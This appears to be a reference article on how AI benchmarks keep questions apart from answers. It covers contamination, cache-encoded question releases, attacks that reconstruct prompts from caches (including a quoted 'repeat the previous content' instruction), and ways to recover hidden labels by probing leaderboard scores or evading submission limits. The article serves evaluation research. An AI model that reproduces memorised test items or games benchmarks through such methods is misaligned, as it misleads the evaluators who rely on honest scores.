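# Which AI benchmarks can have their inputs separated from their outputs

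## Why evaluators separate questions from answers, and what can tie them together

Input-output decoupling is the practice of storing, releasing or processing an AI benchmark's questions separately from their answers. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers, companies and governments use to measure and compare what AI systems can do. The comparison fails if a system has already been exposed to the answers, which happens easily because large language models are trained on enormous amounts of web text that can include published tests. Keeping questions and answers apart is one defence. It suits tests that resemble a written exam, where every question exists before any model is tested. It works less well when the test changes in response to the model, when an answer reveals its question, or when the correct answer changes.

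### The parts of a benchmark item

Each item in a benchmark has three parts. The input is everything the model being tested receives, such as a question, a document, a user's message, a web page or the result of a command. The reference answer, or gold standard, is the answer, label or test result that the evaluator treats as correct. The scorer is the rule or program that scores the model's output by comparing it with the reference answer.

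One item in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, begins "Predators eat" and offers four endings: lions, humans, bunnies and grass. The input is the unfinished sentence with its four options, and the reference answer is C, bunnies. The scorer checks whether the model chose C.

Evaluation software also separates questions from answers. In Inspect, the testing framework of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a dataset is typically a table with one column for the prompt and another for the ideal answer or grading guidance, and a separate scorer grades the responses. Some items also include background text, but Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks* that an evaluator can always merge this text into the question without losing anything.

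Scorers vary more than inputs do. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark. Among those from the first eight months of 2026, 59.6% scored outputs against a reference or with a metric, 40.3% used a language model as judge, and 28.4% ran the output or inspected its effects on a system. Many papers did more than one of these. The "answer" an evaluator wants to protect may therefore be a single letter, a page of marking guidance or a suite of software tests.

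### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about the answers other than by using the ability the test should measure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this information enters training data: web scrapes that collect the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce its problems, fine-tuning data that imitates its questions, and developers who deliberately add test items to climb a leaderboard. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can still point to the right answer. A model with internet access can also find answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, call this solution contamination.

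*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this effect in four public base models, which have had general pre-training and little else. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered an OpenBookQA question about saving for a vacation, then wrote out the next items of the test in order, including "Predators eat", with their options and correct answers, none of which were in its prompt. It reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA items with their answers, and 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's 16.6-point loss is a rough estimate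 of what memorisation contributed, because the rescoring also removes credit for leaked questions the model could have solved unaided, while the matching rule accepts no paraphrases and so misses some leaks.

### Where an evaluator can make the cut

What ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorised was pairs, each question together with its answer. A bare list of answers (C, A, D, B) is of little use to a model that does not know which questions they belong to. A bare list of questions is safer than the pairs, though only until somebody solves them and posts the solutions. This is why evaluators try to break the pairs up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators, accordingly recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce the risk of contamination. The cut can come in several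 places:

- The evaluator publishes the questions, withholds the answers and marks all submissions itself.
- The evaluator publishes each answer only as a hash, a string that anyone can compute from the answer but cannot practically turn back into it, as Bricman proposes.
- The answers stay readable and the questions do not: Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose releasing each question as the internal numbers that a model computes while reading it.
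- A trusted host keeps the whole test and runs other people's models on it, as NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has begun to do.
- A separate grading program holds the expected answers outside the machine on which the model's work runs, which is the design that Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built for coding agents.

Even if a benchmark hides its answers from a model during the test, the model may have seen them in training. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. Only the tests that check the result specify the vocal ranges, and the model cannot see those tests while it works. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, asked to list its instructions for this task, stated all four ranges. The most likely explanation is that its training data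 included the test files or something derived from them.

### Static and interactive evaluation

Hashing answers, encoding questions and locking a test in a vault all assume that there is a finished object to hash, encode or lock up. In a static evaluation there is. The evaluator fixes the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ before the model produces anything, and the model produces each output from the corresponding input:

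$$y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, and $\sim$ means "drawn from", since a model may give different answers to the same question. What the model writes in $y_3$ does not affect $x_4$. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that this format became dominant because it made comparisons easy to scale and repeat, and because it suited tasks such as translation or classification, where nearly everything relevant is already in the prompt.

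In an interactive evaluation the model's outputs affect what it sees next:

$$x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t, y_t)$$

$P$ is whatever responds to the model: a person, a program that simulates a user, or an environment, meaning the program, website or machine that the model acts on. The full sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ of one run is its trajectory. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, makes the same distinction and adds a hidden state between reply and response. The model's reply changes this state, which might be a user's goals or the progress of a repair, and the next input comes from the changed state.

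If a model can choose among ten actions at each step, five steps allow $10^5$, or 100,000, different histories. A model that writes free text has far more choices at each step. An evaluator who wants to prepare inputs in advance can store the opening input and the rules that generate the rest, but there is no fixed list of inputs to store.

Whether a test is static or interactive does not depend on its number of turns. Suppose a test asks a model to explain why ice floats, then sends a second message, written months earlier, asking for the same explanation for a six-year-old. Every model gets that second message, whatever its first reply. That reply stays in view, so $y_2$ can depend on $y_1$, but $x_2$ cannot, which makes the test static. If the second message came instead from a simulated pupil who asks about the step the model explained worst, the test would be interactive. Xuan and colleagues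 call scripted dialogues like the first one sequential only. They also don't count private reasoning or hidden computation through tool calls as interaction, but a single tool call is enough if its result changes what the model has to deal with next.

Not everyone uses the words this way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines a multi-turn evaluation as one that uses successive queries instead of a single static prompt, which covers both versions of the ice test. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the model's actions must influence states, observations or rewards beyond a single test instance. Read literally, that would exclude a task in which an agent clicks through a website for an hour if the site resets before the next task. Whether inputs can be separated from outputs depends on whether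 the last output affects the next input, so the definition used by Xuan and by Li is the useful one here.

A fixed list of tasks can also be interactive. Wang found that the share of benchmark papers with interactive evaluation rose from 9.5% in January to August 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026, while about 95% used fixed collections of questions, tasks or starting states in both periods. A quarter of the 2026 papers combined a fixed collection with interactive evaluation. Wang gives the example of Asuka-Bench, whose 50 web-development tasks never change, but where the agent revises its code after feedback from a browser-based check. Wang validated which papers belonged in the collection, but not the language model's labels for their designs. A labelling error of 5% in each period would not erase the rise in interactive evaluation.

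### Three ties between inputs and outputs

Al-Lawati and colleagues expect their format to work where inputs and outputs are structurally independent, and to work less well where the two are tightly coupled or the context changes from turn to turn. "Tightly coupled" covers several different problems, and a fix for one may not help with another. The three labels that follow are this reference's own, not standard terms.

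**Feedback dependence** means that later inputs depend on the model's earlier outputs.

> A simulated customer asks for a refund.
> The customer gives the order number only if the model asks for it.

Interaction between the solver and the benchmark obstructs any method that has to process all inputs beforehand, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the evaluator from protecting the answers. In *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems, the solver must find out about a hidden test case by sending a limited number of queries to a judging program. The evaluator can lock away the hidden case from the start, but can't process the judge's replies beforehand because they don't exist until the solver sends its queries.

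**Answer disclosure** means that a published reference answer reveals much of the input it belongs to.

> Input: a 600-word news article. Reference answer: "The council closed the Mill Street bridge
> on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports."

Anyone who reads that summary knows the core of the article, whereas a letter from A to D carries at most two bits of information and reveals almost nothing about its question. Al-Lawati and colleagues release answers in plain text because they reason that a model without the input cannot connect a solution with its question. That reasoning is sound for a letter but doubtful for a summary. What an answer reveals about its question matters only when an evaluator hides the question and publishes the answer.

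**Grading dependence** means that an answer's correctness depends on the date, a running system or the steps the model took, so the evaluator cannot determine it in advance from the input alone.

Suppose a benchmark asks "Who is the mayor of this city?" and its stored answer is the mayor in 2019. If a later mayor is now in office, a model that names the present mayor loses the point.

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) measures this failure as the proportion of cases in which a model gives an up-to-date answer and is penalised because the label is outdated. Benchmarks that use live web search depend on a running system. Search results vary between runs, so a wrong answer may reflect what the search returned and not the model's reasoning, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. To show why the path matters, Xuan and colleagues compare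 two coding agents whose changes both pass the tests. One writes a brittle patch that nobody could review, while the other isolates the fault and leaves the rest of the program intact. A stored list of correct test results cannot distinguish between them, so it is not enough for a benchmark meant to measure careful engineering.

The three ties are independent, so a test can have any of eight combinations of them, including none. An invented task can illustrate each combination.

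| Task | Feedback dependence | Answer disclosure | Grading dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four endings to a sentence | no | no | no |
| Find a fixed hidden number by asking "higher or lower?" | yes | no | no |
| Summarise a fixed article; the reference summary is public | no | yes | no |
| Name the current mayor | no | no | yes |
| Question a simulated witness with a fixed story, then write a statement; the reference statement is public | yes | yes | no |
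| Cancel an order for a simulated customer without breaking the shop's rules along the way | yes | no | yes |
| Bring a fixed encyclopedia entry up to date; a reference version is public | no | yes | yes |
| Research a company on the live web and write a report; a reference report is public | yes | yes | yes |

Questions and answers may also be tied together in only part of an item. In the order-cancelling task, the customer's opening message is the same for every model, so an evaluator can encode or withhold it even though the rest of the conversation does not exist yet. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that their format may suit particular components of a benchmark even when it cannot cover the whole benchmark.

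## Multiple-choice questions published as a model's internal numbers

A multiple-choice test has none of the three ties, so it is the easiest case for any method of separating inputs from outputs. The most unusual method publishes the answers in plain text and the questions only as a model's internal numbers, and multiple-choice tests are the easiest case for it too.

The best-known test of this type is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), with 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists it among the datasets with the most reported contamination. Encoding MMLU now would not remove the copies already in training data, so the format could only protect new tests of the same kind. An invented question in MMLU's format can still show how it works:

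> Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
> A. Oxygen  B. Nitrogen  C. Carbon dioxide  D. Helium
> Answer:

The input is everything down to "Answer:". The reference answer, $Y$, is the letter C.

### The key-value cache

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The list for token $i$ as it leaves layer $l$ is called the token's hidden state, $h_i^{(l)}$.

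Inside each layer, the model multiplies the incoming hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = h_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = h_i W_K, \qquad v_i = h_i W_V$$

It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. A good match gives the earlier token's value a large weight in the result:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

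Here $d$ is the length of a key. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 inside the exponentials, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so $o_i$ consists mostly of the first token's value.

The sums stop at $i$ because a token uses no information from the tokens after it. Adding a token at the end therefore leaves the keys and values of all earlier tokens unchanged, so the model can store them in a key-value cache instead of reprocessing the whole text for each new token. The cache doesn't include earlier queries because later tokens don't use them.

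### What the evaluator releases

For a question of $t$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing three things:

$$\left(K^{(1)}, V^{(1)}, \dots, K^{(L)}, V^{(L)};\;\; h_t^{(L-1)};\;\; Y\right)$$

These are the cached keys and values for every layer, the hidden state of the last token as it leaves the next-to-last layer, and the answer in plain text. For the photosynthesis question, the last token is the colon after "Answer". Generation continues from there:

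1. The model multiplies $h_t^{(L-1)}$ by the final layer's query matrix.
2. It compares this query with the final layer's cached keys, mixes the cached values accordingly and completes the layer's other operations.
3. It converts the resulting hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If "C" has the highest score, the model answers C.
4. If the answer needs more tokens, the model passes "C" through all the layers, adds its keys and values to the cache, and repeats the process.

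The scorer compares the output with $Y$ as usual. The model has answered without receiving the text of the question.

The proposal relies on an asymmetry between this process and training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. The calculation requires the tokens themselves, and the release leaves them out.

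In this position paper, Al-Lawati and colleagues support each part of the design with other people's results and call on researchers to build and test the whole. They did not test it themselves by encoding a benchmark, translating it for a second model and comparing the scores with those from plain text.

### Three properties and two routes between models

Al-Lawati and colleagues call a dataset in this form contamination-resistant if models can still be tested on it but training on it does not improve their general performance. They require three properties, written with $\mathcal{D}$ for the original dataset, $\phi(\mathcal{D})$ for the encoded one and $\mathcal{M}$ for the model.

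- **Irreversibility:** reconstructing the text from $\phi(\mathcal{D})$ should be computationally difficult, or too expensive to do at scale.
- **Equivalence:** the model should give approximately the same output for both forms, $\mathcal{M}(\phi(\mathcal{D})) \approx \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D})$.
- **Interoperability:** it should be possible to convert $\phi(\mathcal{D})$ into a form that another model can use, and this converted form should also have the first two properties.

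The third is necessary because each model encodes text differently. A cache from LLaMA-2 7B is useless for a model with different weights, and an evaluator can't publish a separate encoding for every model.

In the near-term route, the evaluator publishes the questions in the format of a widely used model, called the anchor. Each developer then computes a mapping from the anchor's format to the tested model's format, and can reuse it for every later benchmark with the same anchor. Al-Lawati and colleagues take the mathematics from Cross-LoRA, a method for moving a fine-tuning update between models. Cross-LoRA extracts the dominant directions from both models' weights and finds the linear maps that best align them. Because it was built to move changes to weights, applying it to caches is an extension that still needs testing.

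The long-term route describes every text by its similarity to a fixed set of sample texts:

$$\left[\mathrm{sim}(x, a_1), \dots, \mathrm{sim}(x, a_k)\right]$$

The photosynthesis question might have a similarity of 0.8 to a passage about leaves and 0.1 to one about tax law. Two models may give these texts quite different coordinates but the same similarities, much as two maps with different grids show the same distances. About 100 to 500 samples may be enough. But a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, continues from keys and values rather than a list of similarities, so the similarities must also be converted into the target model's own format.

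### Which benchmarks should fit

Al-Lawati and colleagues sort benchmarks by whether inputs and outputs stay structurally independent:

| Type | Examples | Reason given | Expected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn questions | MMLU, SQuAD, HumanEval | Separate question-answer pairs | Compatible |
| Classification and labelling | GLUE, SuperGLUE, ImageNet | Clear boundary between item and label | Compatible |
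| Multimodal | COCO, Flickr30K | Images are inputs, captions are outputs | Compatible |
| Code generation | CodeContests, APPS | Problems are inputs, solutions are outputs | Compatible |
| Summarization | CNN/DailyMail, XSum | Articles are inputs, summaries are outputs | Compatible |
| Multi-turn conversation | CoQA, QuAC, MultiWOZ | Later turns depend on or change earlier context | Doubtful |
| Agentic | WebShop, ALFWorld | Actions change later observations | Doubtful |
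| Interactive or adaptive | DynaBench, AdaTest | Test items change in response to outputs | Doubtful |
| Implicit or evolving gold standards | GAIA, MLE-bench | Correctness depends on the trajectory | Doubtful |

The list is a forecast, since nobody has yet run these benchmarks in the proposed format. It also doesn't account for how much a plaintext answer reveals, although a published program or summary can give away the task it was written for. Neither problem applies to MMLU, so the remaining question is whether the format itself is affordable, secure and accurate.

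### How much space the questions take

LLaMA-2 7B stores a key and a value for each token in each of its 32 layers. Both contain 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number:

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes}$$

That is about 0.5 MB per token, or roughly 50 GB for 100,000 tokens, the figure Al-Lawati and colleagues also give. They argue that compression reduces this to 350 MB, citing PyramidKV, a method that discards part of the cache. They report that keeping 12% of the cache maintains performance and that keeping 0.7% has only a subtle effect.

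The 350 MB figure matches keeping 0.7% of the 50 GB. Keeping 12% would take 6 GB, about 17 times as much. In their conference poster, Al-Lawati and colleagues nevertheless give 12% and 350 MB together and attribute the smaller size to dropping low-value entries. To get from 6 GB to 350 MB that way, an evaluator would have to drop 94% of the entries that the first round of compression kept.

The poster gives 3.7 GB for the whole of MMLU. At 350 MB per 100,000 tokens, this implies about 1.06 million tokens, or 75 per question. A 75-token question has $75 \times 32 = 2{,}400$ key-value pairs in LLaMA-2 7B. Keeping 0.7% of them would leave 17, so at least 15 of the 32 layers would keep nothing of the question. A long document may be repetitive enough to withstand such a cut, but a short exam question probably is not. Keeping 12% would leave nine tokens per layer and bring MMLU to about 65 GB.

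In *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*, Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2026) report compressing KV caches by up to 20 times while maintaining reasoning and long-context accuracy. Their tests included MMLU. If the same ratio held for LLaMA-2 7B, MMLU would take about 28 GB.

The choice of anchor model matters just as much. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) surveyed the most-downloaded families of open models and found that within a year every family except Meta's had moved its newest model away from a plain per-token cache of keys and values. Some now store a compressed version for each token, while others replace most of the per-token cache with a fixed-size state that summarises the whole prompt. In the table below, the per-token and per-prompt sizes for the four newer models come from Kvedaras and Rasymas,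 and the last column is a calculation that assumes 14,042 questions of 75 tokens for every model.

| Anchor model | Cache per token | Fixed state per prompt | All of MMLU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 524 KB | none | about 550 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 147 KB | none | about 155 GB |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 31 KB | none | about 33 GB |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 8 KB | 44 MB | about 625 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66 KB | 155 MB | about 2,250 GB |

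A fixed state saves space on long documents but takes up more space than it saves on short questions. Kimi-Linear-48B has the smallest cache per token in the table, but it needs about 19 times as much space for MMLU as Kimi-VL-A3B.

### Asking the model to repeat the question

If a model can answer a question from its cache, perhaps it can also write the question out. The following argument is a derivation from the definitions, not a result from the paper. Let $c$ be the instruction "Repeat the text above word for word". A capable model that receives the dataset's text and then $c$ will return the text, so $\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D}, c) \approx \mathcal{D}$. If the encoded form is equivalent to the text whatever follows it, then

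$$\mathcal{M}(\phi(\mathcal{D}), c) \approx \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D}, c) \approx \mathcal{D}$$

and the encoding is reversible. Nothing in the format stops anyone from adding $c$, because the model processes an added instruction exactly as it processes its own generated words.

One option is to require equivalence only for the answer to the question. The cache would then have to lose the wording but keep whatever determines the answer. This is conceivable for the photosynthesis question, where the gist is enough, but harder when the answer depends on a single digit or the word "not".

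Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, tried this attack on caches from 1,000 real chat prompts. They added the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to each cache and compared the output with the original prompt using ROUGE-L, which scores shared words in the same order from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.42. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and several had not been trained to follow instructions, so a current model may repeat more of the prompt.

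Their other two attacks don't require the model to follow an instruction. The first is algebraic. A value is a hidden state multiplied by a known matrix, so an attacker can try to undo the multiplication. In the first layer, this recovers the token itself. The second attack is a guided search. The attacker runs a candidate token through a copy of the model, compares the resulting key or value with the one in the cache, and tries another candidate if they differ. After finding the first token, the attacker moves on to the second. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the algebraic attack on the first layer, for the search on the last layer after calibration on known texts, and for the instruction to repeat.

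| Model that made the cache | Weights the attacker has | Algebra | Search | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | the same | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.687 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | the same | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.315 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | the same | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.447 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the same | 0.186 | 0.996 | 0.286 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | the version before fine-tuning | 0.000 | 0.479 | 0.421 |
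| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss this work and offer four main defences. The first is grouped-query attention, a design in which several queries share one set of keys and values. This makes the matrices rectangular, so an attacker usually can't divide them out, and Al-Lawati and colleagues conclude that inversion is much less effective on modern models. That is true of the algebraic attack on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the search recovers almost everything from the same model. The search also needs only one layer of the cache, and the proposed release contains every layer.

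Their second defence is that internal representations are lossy, with many texts mapping to similar numbers. But similar numbers can still be told apart. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under standard training two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. They compared about five billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no two prompts with the same state. Their search algorithm then reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position in a layer, which the proposed release doesn't directly contain. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), only one text is correct, so the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently.

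Discarding or compressing part of the cache loses information and can disrupt an exact search. But Luo and colleagues point out that the instruction to repeat still works on what remains, because these methods tend to keep the gist. Removing enough information to hide the wording may also change the answers.

The third defence is obfuscation. Luo and colleagues developed KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and random reordering. It reduced reconstruction to the level of noise with almost no loss of accuracy. KV-Cloak is meant for a company that scrambles and unscrambles its own caches, but every evaluator of a public benchmark needs to use the cache. Anyone with the key can recover the original cache and search it, so a trusted host would have to keep the key.

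Withholding the anchor model's weights is the strongest of the four, because every attack that used an unrelated model's weights failed (last row of the table). A third party would own the anchor and encode benchmarks for others, which Al-Lawati and colleagues consider far less work than hosting private tests. However, their near-term translation method computes its mappings from both models' weights, so the owner would have to compute them as well. Protection also weakens after translation, because the evaluator then holds a cache in the tested model's format, knows that model's weights, and can prompt it to repeat the question.

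The attack takes little computing power. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, Luo and colleagues needed an average of 2.17 seconds to search one layer when they tried only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary. At that speed, an attacker could work through MMLU's 14,042 questions in about eight and a half hours, though this faster, uncalibrated search makes more errors than the one in the table. A larger anchor model would slow the attack, but probably not enough to make it too expensive for a company that trains language models.

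### Training on the encoded questions

Al-Lawati and colleagues also claim that nobody can fine-tune a model on the release ("Fine-tuning is blocked too", as they put it on their poster). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually with the loss calculated only on the answers. They argue that it requires the full text of the question to produce the hidden states for the answer.

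The generation procedure suggests otherwise. As a derivation again, take the loss on the answer with the released numbers held constant:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta\left(Y \mid K, V, h_t^{(L-1)}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A model that can generate an answer from the cache can also compute the probability of the letter C, and therefore this loss and its gradient. The gradient shows how to change the weights to make C more likely. With a one-letter answer, it reaches only the final layer and the output step, because $h_t^{(L-1)}$ is fixed. To train the other layers, a developer can add a few words after the cached question, such as "The correct option is", because those words pass through every layer.

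Existing methods do most of this. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, trains keys and values that don't correspond to any actual text, while keeping the model's weights fixed. This shows that gradients pass through attention to an artificial prefix. Fine-tuning on the release would instead keep the prefix fixed and change the weights.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, do the second of these. Their method reads a long document once, freezes the cached keys and values, and then adjusts only the matrices that produce queries. With Qwen3-4B, it raised average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-document benchmarks. *EASE-TTT* (2026) also trains queries over fixed keys and values. Bansal and colleagues use passages from the document as training targets. Someone with only the encoded benchmark would not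 have those passages, but would have $Y$, which is enough to compute the loss.

*Activated LoRA* (2025) adds small trained components to a model but switches them on only after the context, so they can use the original model's cached keys and values unchanged. A developer could train such a component on pairs of encoded questions and answer letters, then switch it on for the test.

A model trained this way might learn no biology and only associate a particular cache with the letter C. Such a dataset could still meet the formal definition of contamination resistance, which is based on whether training improves general performance. But training on it would raise the benchmark score, which contamination resistance was meant to prevent.

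The format protects better against accidental training on the questions. A program that collects web text for pre-training will not find the photosynthesis question in a file of cached numbers, and standard pre-training does not use such files. This protection lasts until someone reconstructs the questions and posts them.

### Accuracy after translation

Most evaluators would run the test on a model other than the anchor, so the scores depend on how well a translated cache works. Several groups published results on cache translation in 2026, mainly because they wanted one model to take over another's conversation without reprocessing it.

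*Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) used 500 passages of public web text to fit linear maps that translate caches between models of the same family. It then measured retention, which is the target model's accuracy with a translated cache as a share of its normal accuracy. The table shows retention on MMLU and on GSM8K, a school mathematics test in which the models wrote out their reasoning.

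| Source and target | MMLU retention | GSM8K retention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 88.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 73.3% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 69.4% | 36.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 32.0% | 3.2% |

Retaining 32% of a normal score of 78% is no better than guessing, which gives 25% on a test with four options. Most pairs lost more on GSM8K, where the answers are longer, than on MMLU. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that translation errors may accumulate over long outputs.

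If models lose different shares of their accuracy on the encoded test, their ranking can reverse. Suppose two models score 85% and 80% on the plain text. If the first retains 88.5% of its accuracy and the second 95%, they score 75.2% and 76.0% on the encoded test, so the weaker model ranks higher. The anchor model has a further advantage because it needs no translation. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest comparing scores on the plain and encoded versions of existing benchmarks, which would reveal uneven losses before anyone relied on a leaderboard.

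Translation between families can work better than these figures suggest. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, trained several small translators for each pair of models and a rule that chooses among them for each token. On MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, Qwen-3 scored 72.4% normally and 71.7% with a cache from Llama-3.2. In the other direction, Llama-3.2 fell from 56.5% to 55.8%. Gemma-3 was already below chance at 23.5% and fell to 18.9% with a cache from Qwen-3.

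Some scores rose, including Qwen-3's on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. Its score went from 0.26 to 0.54 with a cache from Gemma-3. Such a gain is welcome in a product, but it is a defect in a test because the result no longer measures Qwen-3 alone. Lee and colleagues also translate only the context and give the target model its prompt as text. If that prompt contains part of a question, the model receives more than the proposed benchmark would allow.

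The same caution applies to a result that Al-Lawati and colleagues cite in favour of interoperability. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu et al., 2026) reports average accuracy 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of the individual models, but its method combines the source's cache with the target's own, so the target has also processed the question directly. When Lee and colleagues tested a version that only projects the source's cache into the target's format, Llama-3.2 scored between 21.1% and 27.9% on MMLU-Redux, about the level of guessing.

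Kvedaras and Rasymas achieved close to normal accuracy on several newer designs, for pairs of models that split text into the same tokens. Their experiments are also relevant to secrecy, because they recovered exact tokens from a model's internal numbers. When they translated from Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear with linear maps alone, the target could recall a six-digit code from the prompt only 9% of the time. The translation kept the gist but lost the exact tokens. To recover them, they computed what each of the 163,840 vocabulary entries would look like in the source's first layer and picked the nearest match for each token. Recall rose to 99% for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

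That repair reconstructs the prompt's text, which irreversibility is supposed to prevent. For translation in the opposite direction, Kvedaras and Rasymas gave the translator the tokens directly, because the first layer of Kimi-Linear keeps no separate entry for each token. An evaluator keeping the questions secret could use neither method and would have to accept the accuracy the maps achieve without the exact words.

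## Labels and short answers that are hashed or withheld

Evaluators published questions and protected the answers long before anyone proposed encoding questions as internal numbers. They did this mainly for classification, where a model picks a label from a short list, and for questions with a one-word or one-number answer. How well the protection works depends on the number of possible answers and how often the evaluator reveals a score.

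### Hidden labels on a server

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tests of English sentence understanding. One of them, SST-2, asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Developers could download the test sentences, but for several of the tests the labels had never been public. Developers uploaded their systems' predictions to a website, which returned a score for each test and an average. The site accepted two submissions a day from each user. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a harder successor, added a limit of six a month. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes how platforms such as CodaLab and EvalAI now let anyone run a contest this way, with adjustable quotas.

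Labelling the published questions by hand takes little time. One person could label the 1,821 test sentences in SST-2 in about five hours, at ten seconds each, and a current language model would be much faster. *SuperGLUE* therefore forbids participants from using the unlabelled test data to develop their systems, but this rule relies on their honesty.

Hidden labels also inconvenience honest researchers. The GLUE test labels are still unreleased, so *EmbBERT* (2025) follows earlier work in using the validation set as its test set. The validation labels are public, so this approach loses the protection that the server was built to provide.

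### What a score gives away

Each score reveals something about the hidden labels. On a test with $n$ yes-no questions, a participant can submit "yes" for all of them, then change the first answer to "no" and submit again. The score rises by $1/n$ if the first label is "no" and falls by $1/n$ if it is "yes". Repeating this for each remaining question reveals the whole answer key after $n+1$ submissions.

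Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs fewer submissions to gain an advantage:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the label that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The gain over 50% is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 4,000 hidden labels, a normal approximation gives a final score of about 57% after 400 random submissions and 61% after 1,000. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the final list scored about 50% on 8,000 further labels that were not used in the scoring, because the participant had learned nothing about the task.

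Participants have evaded submission limits. In 2015, the organisers of the ImageNet image-recognition challenge reported that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. They objected that so many attempts let a team pick the best of many similar systems and use the test data to guide its research, but they did not accuse the team of reconstructing labels. They asked the team not to take part for 12 months, and the team apologised. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports that the organisers of a more recent series of vision contests saw signs of the same practice but could not prove it and took no action.

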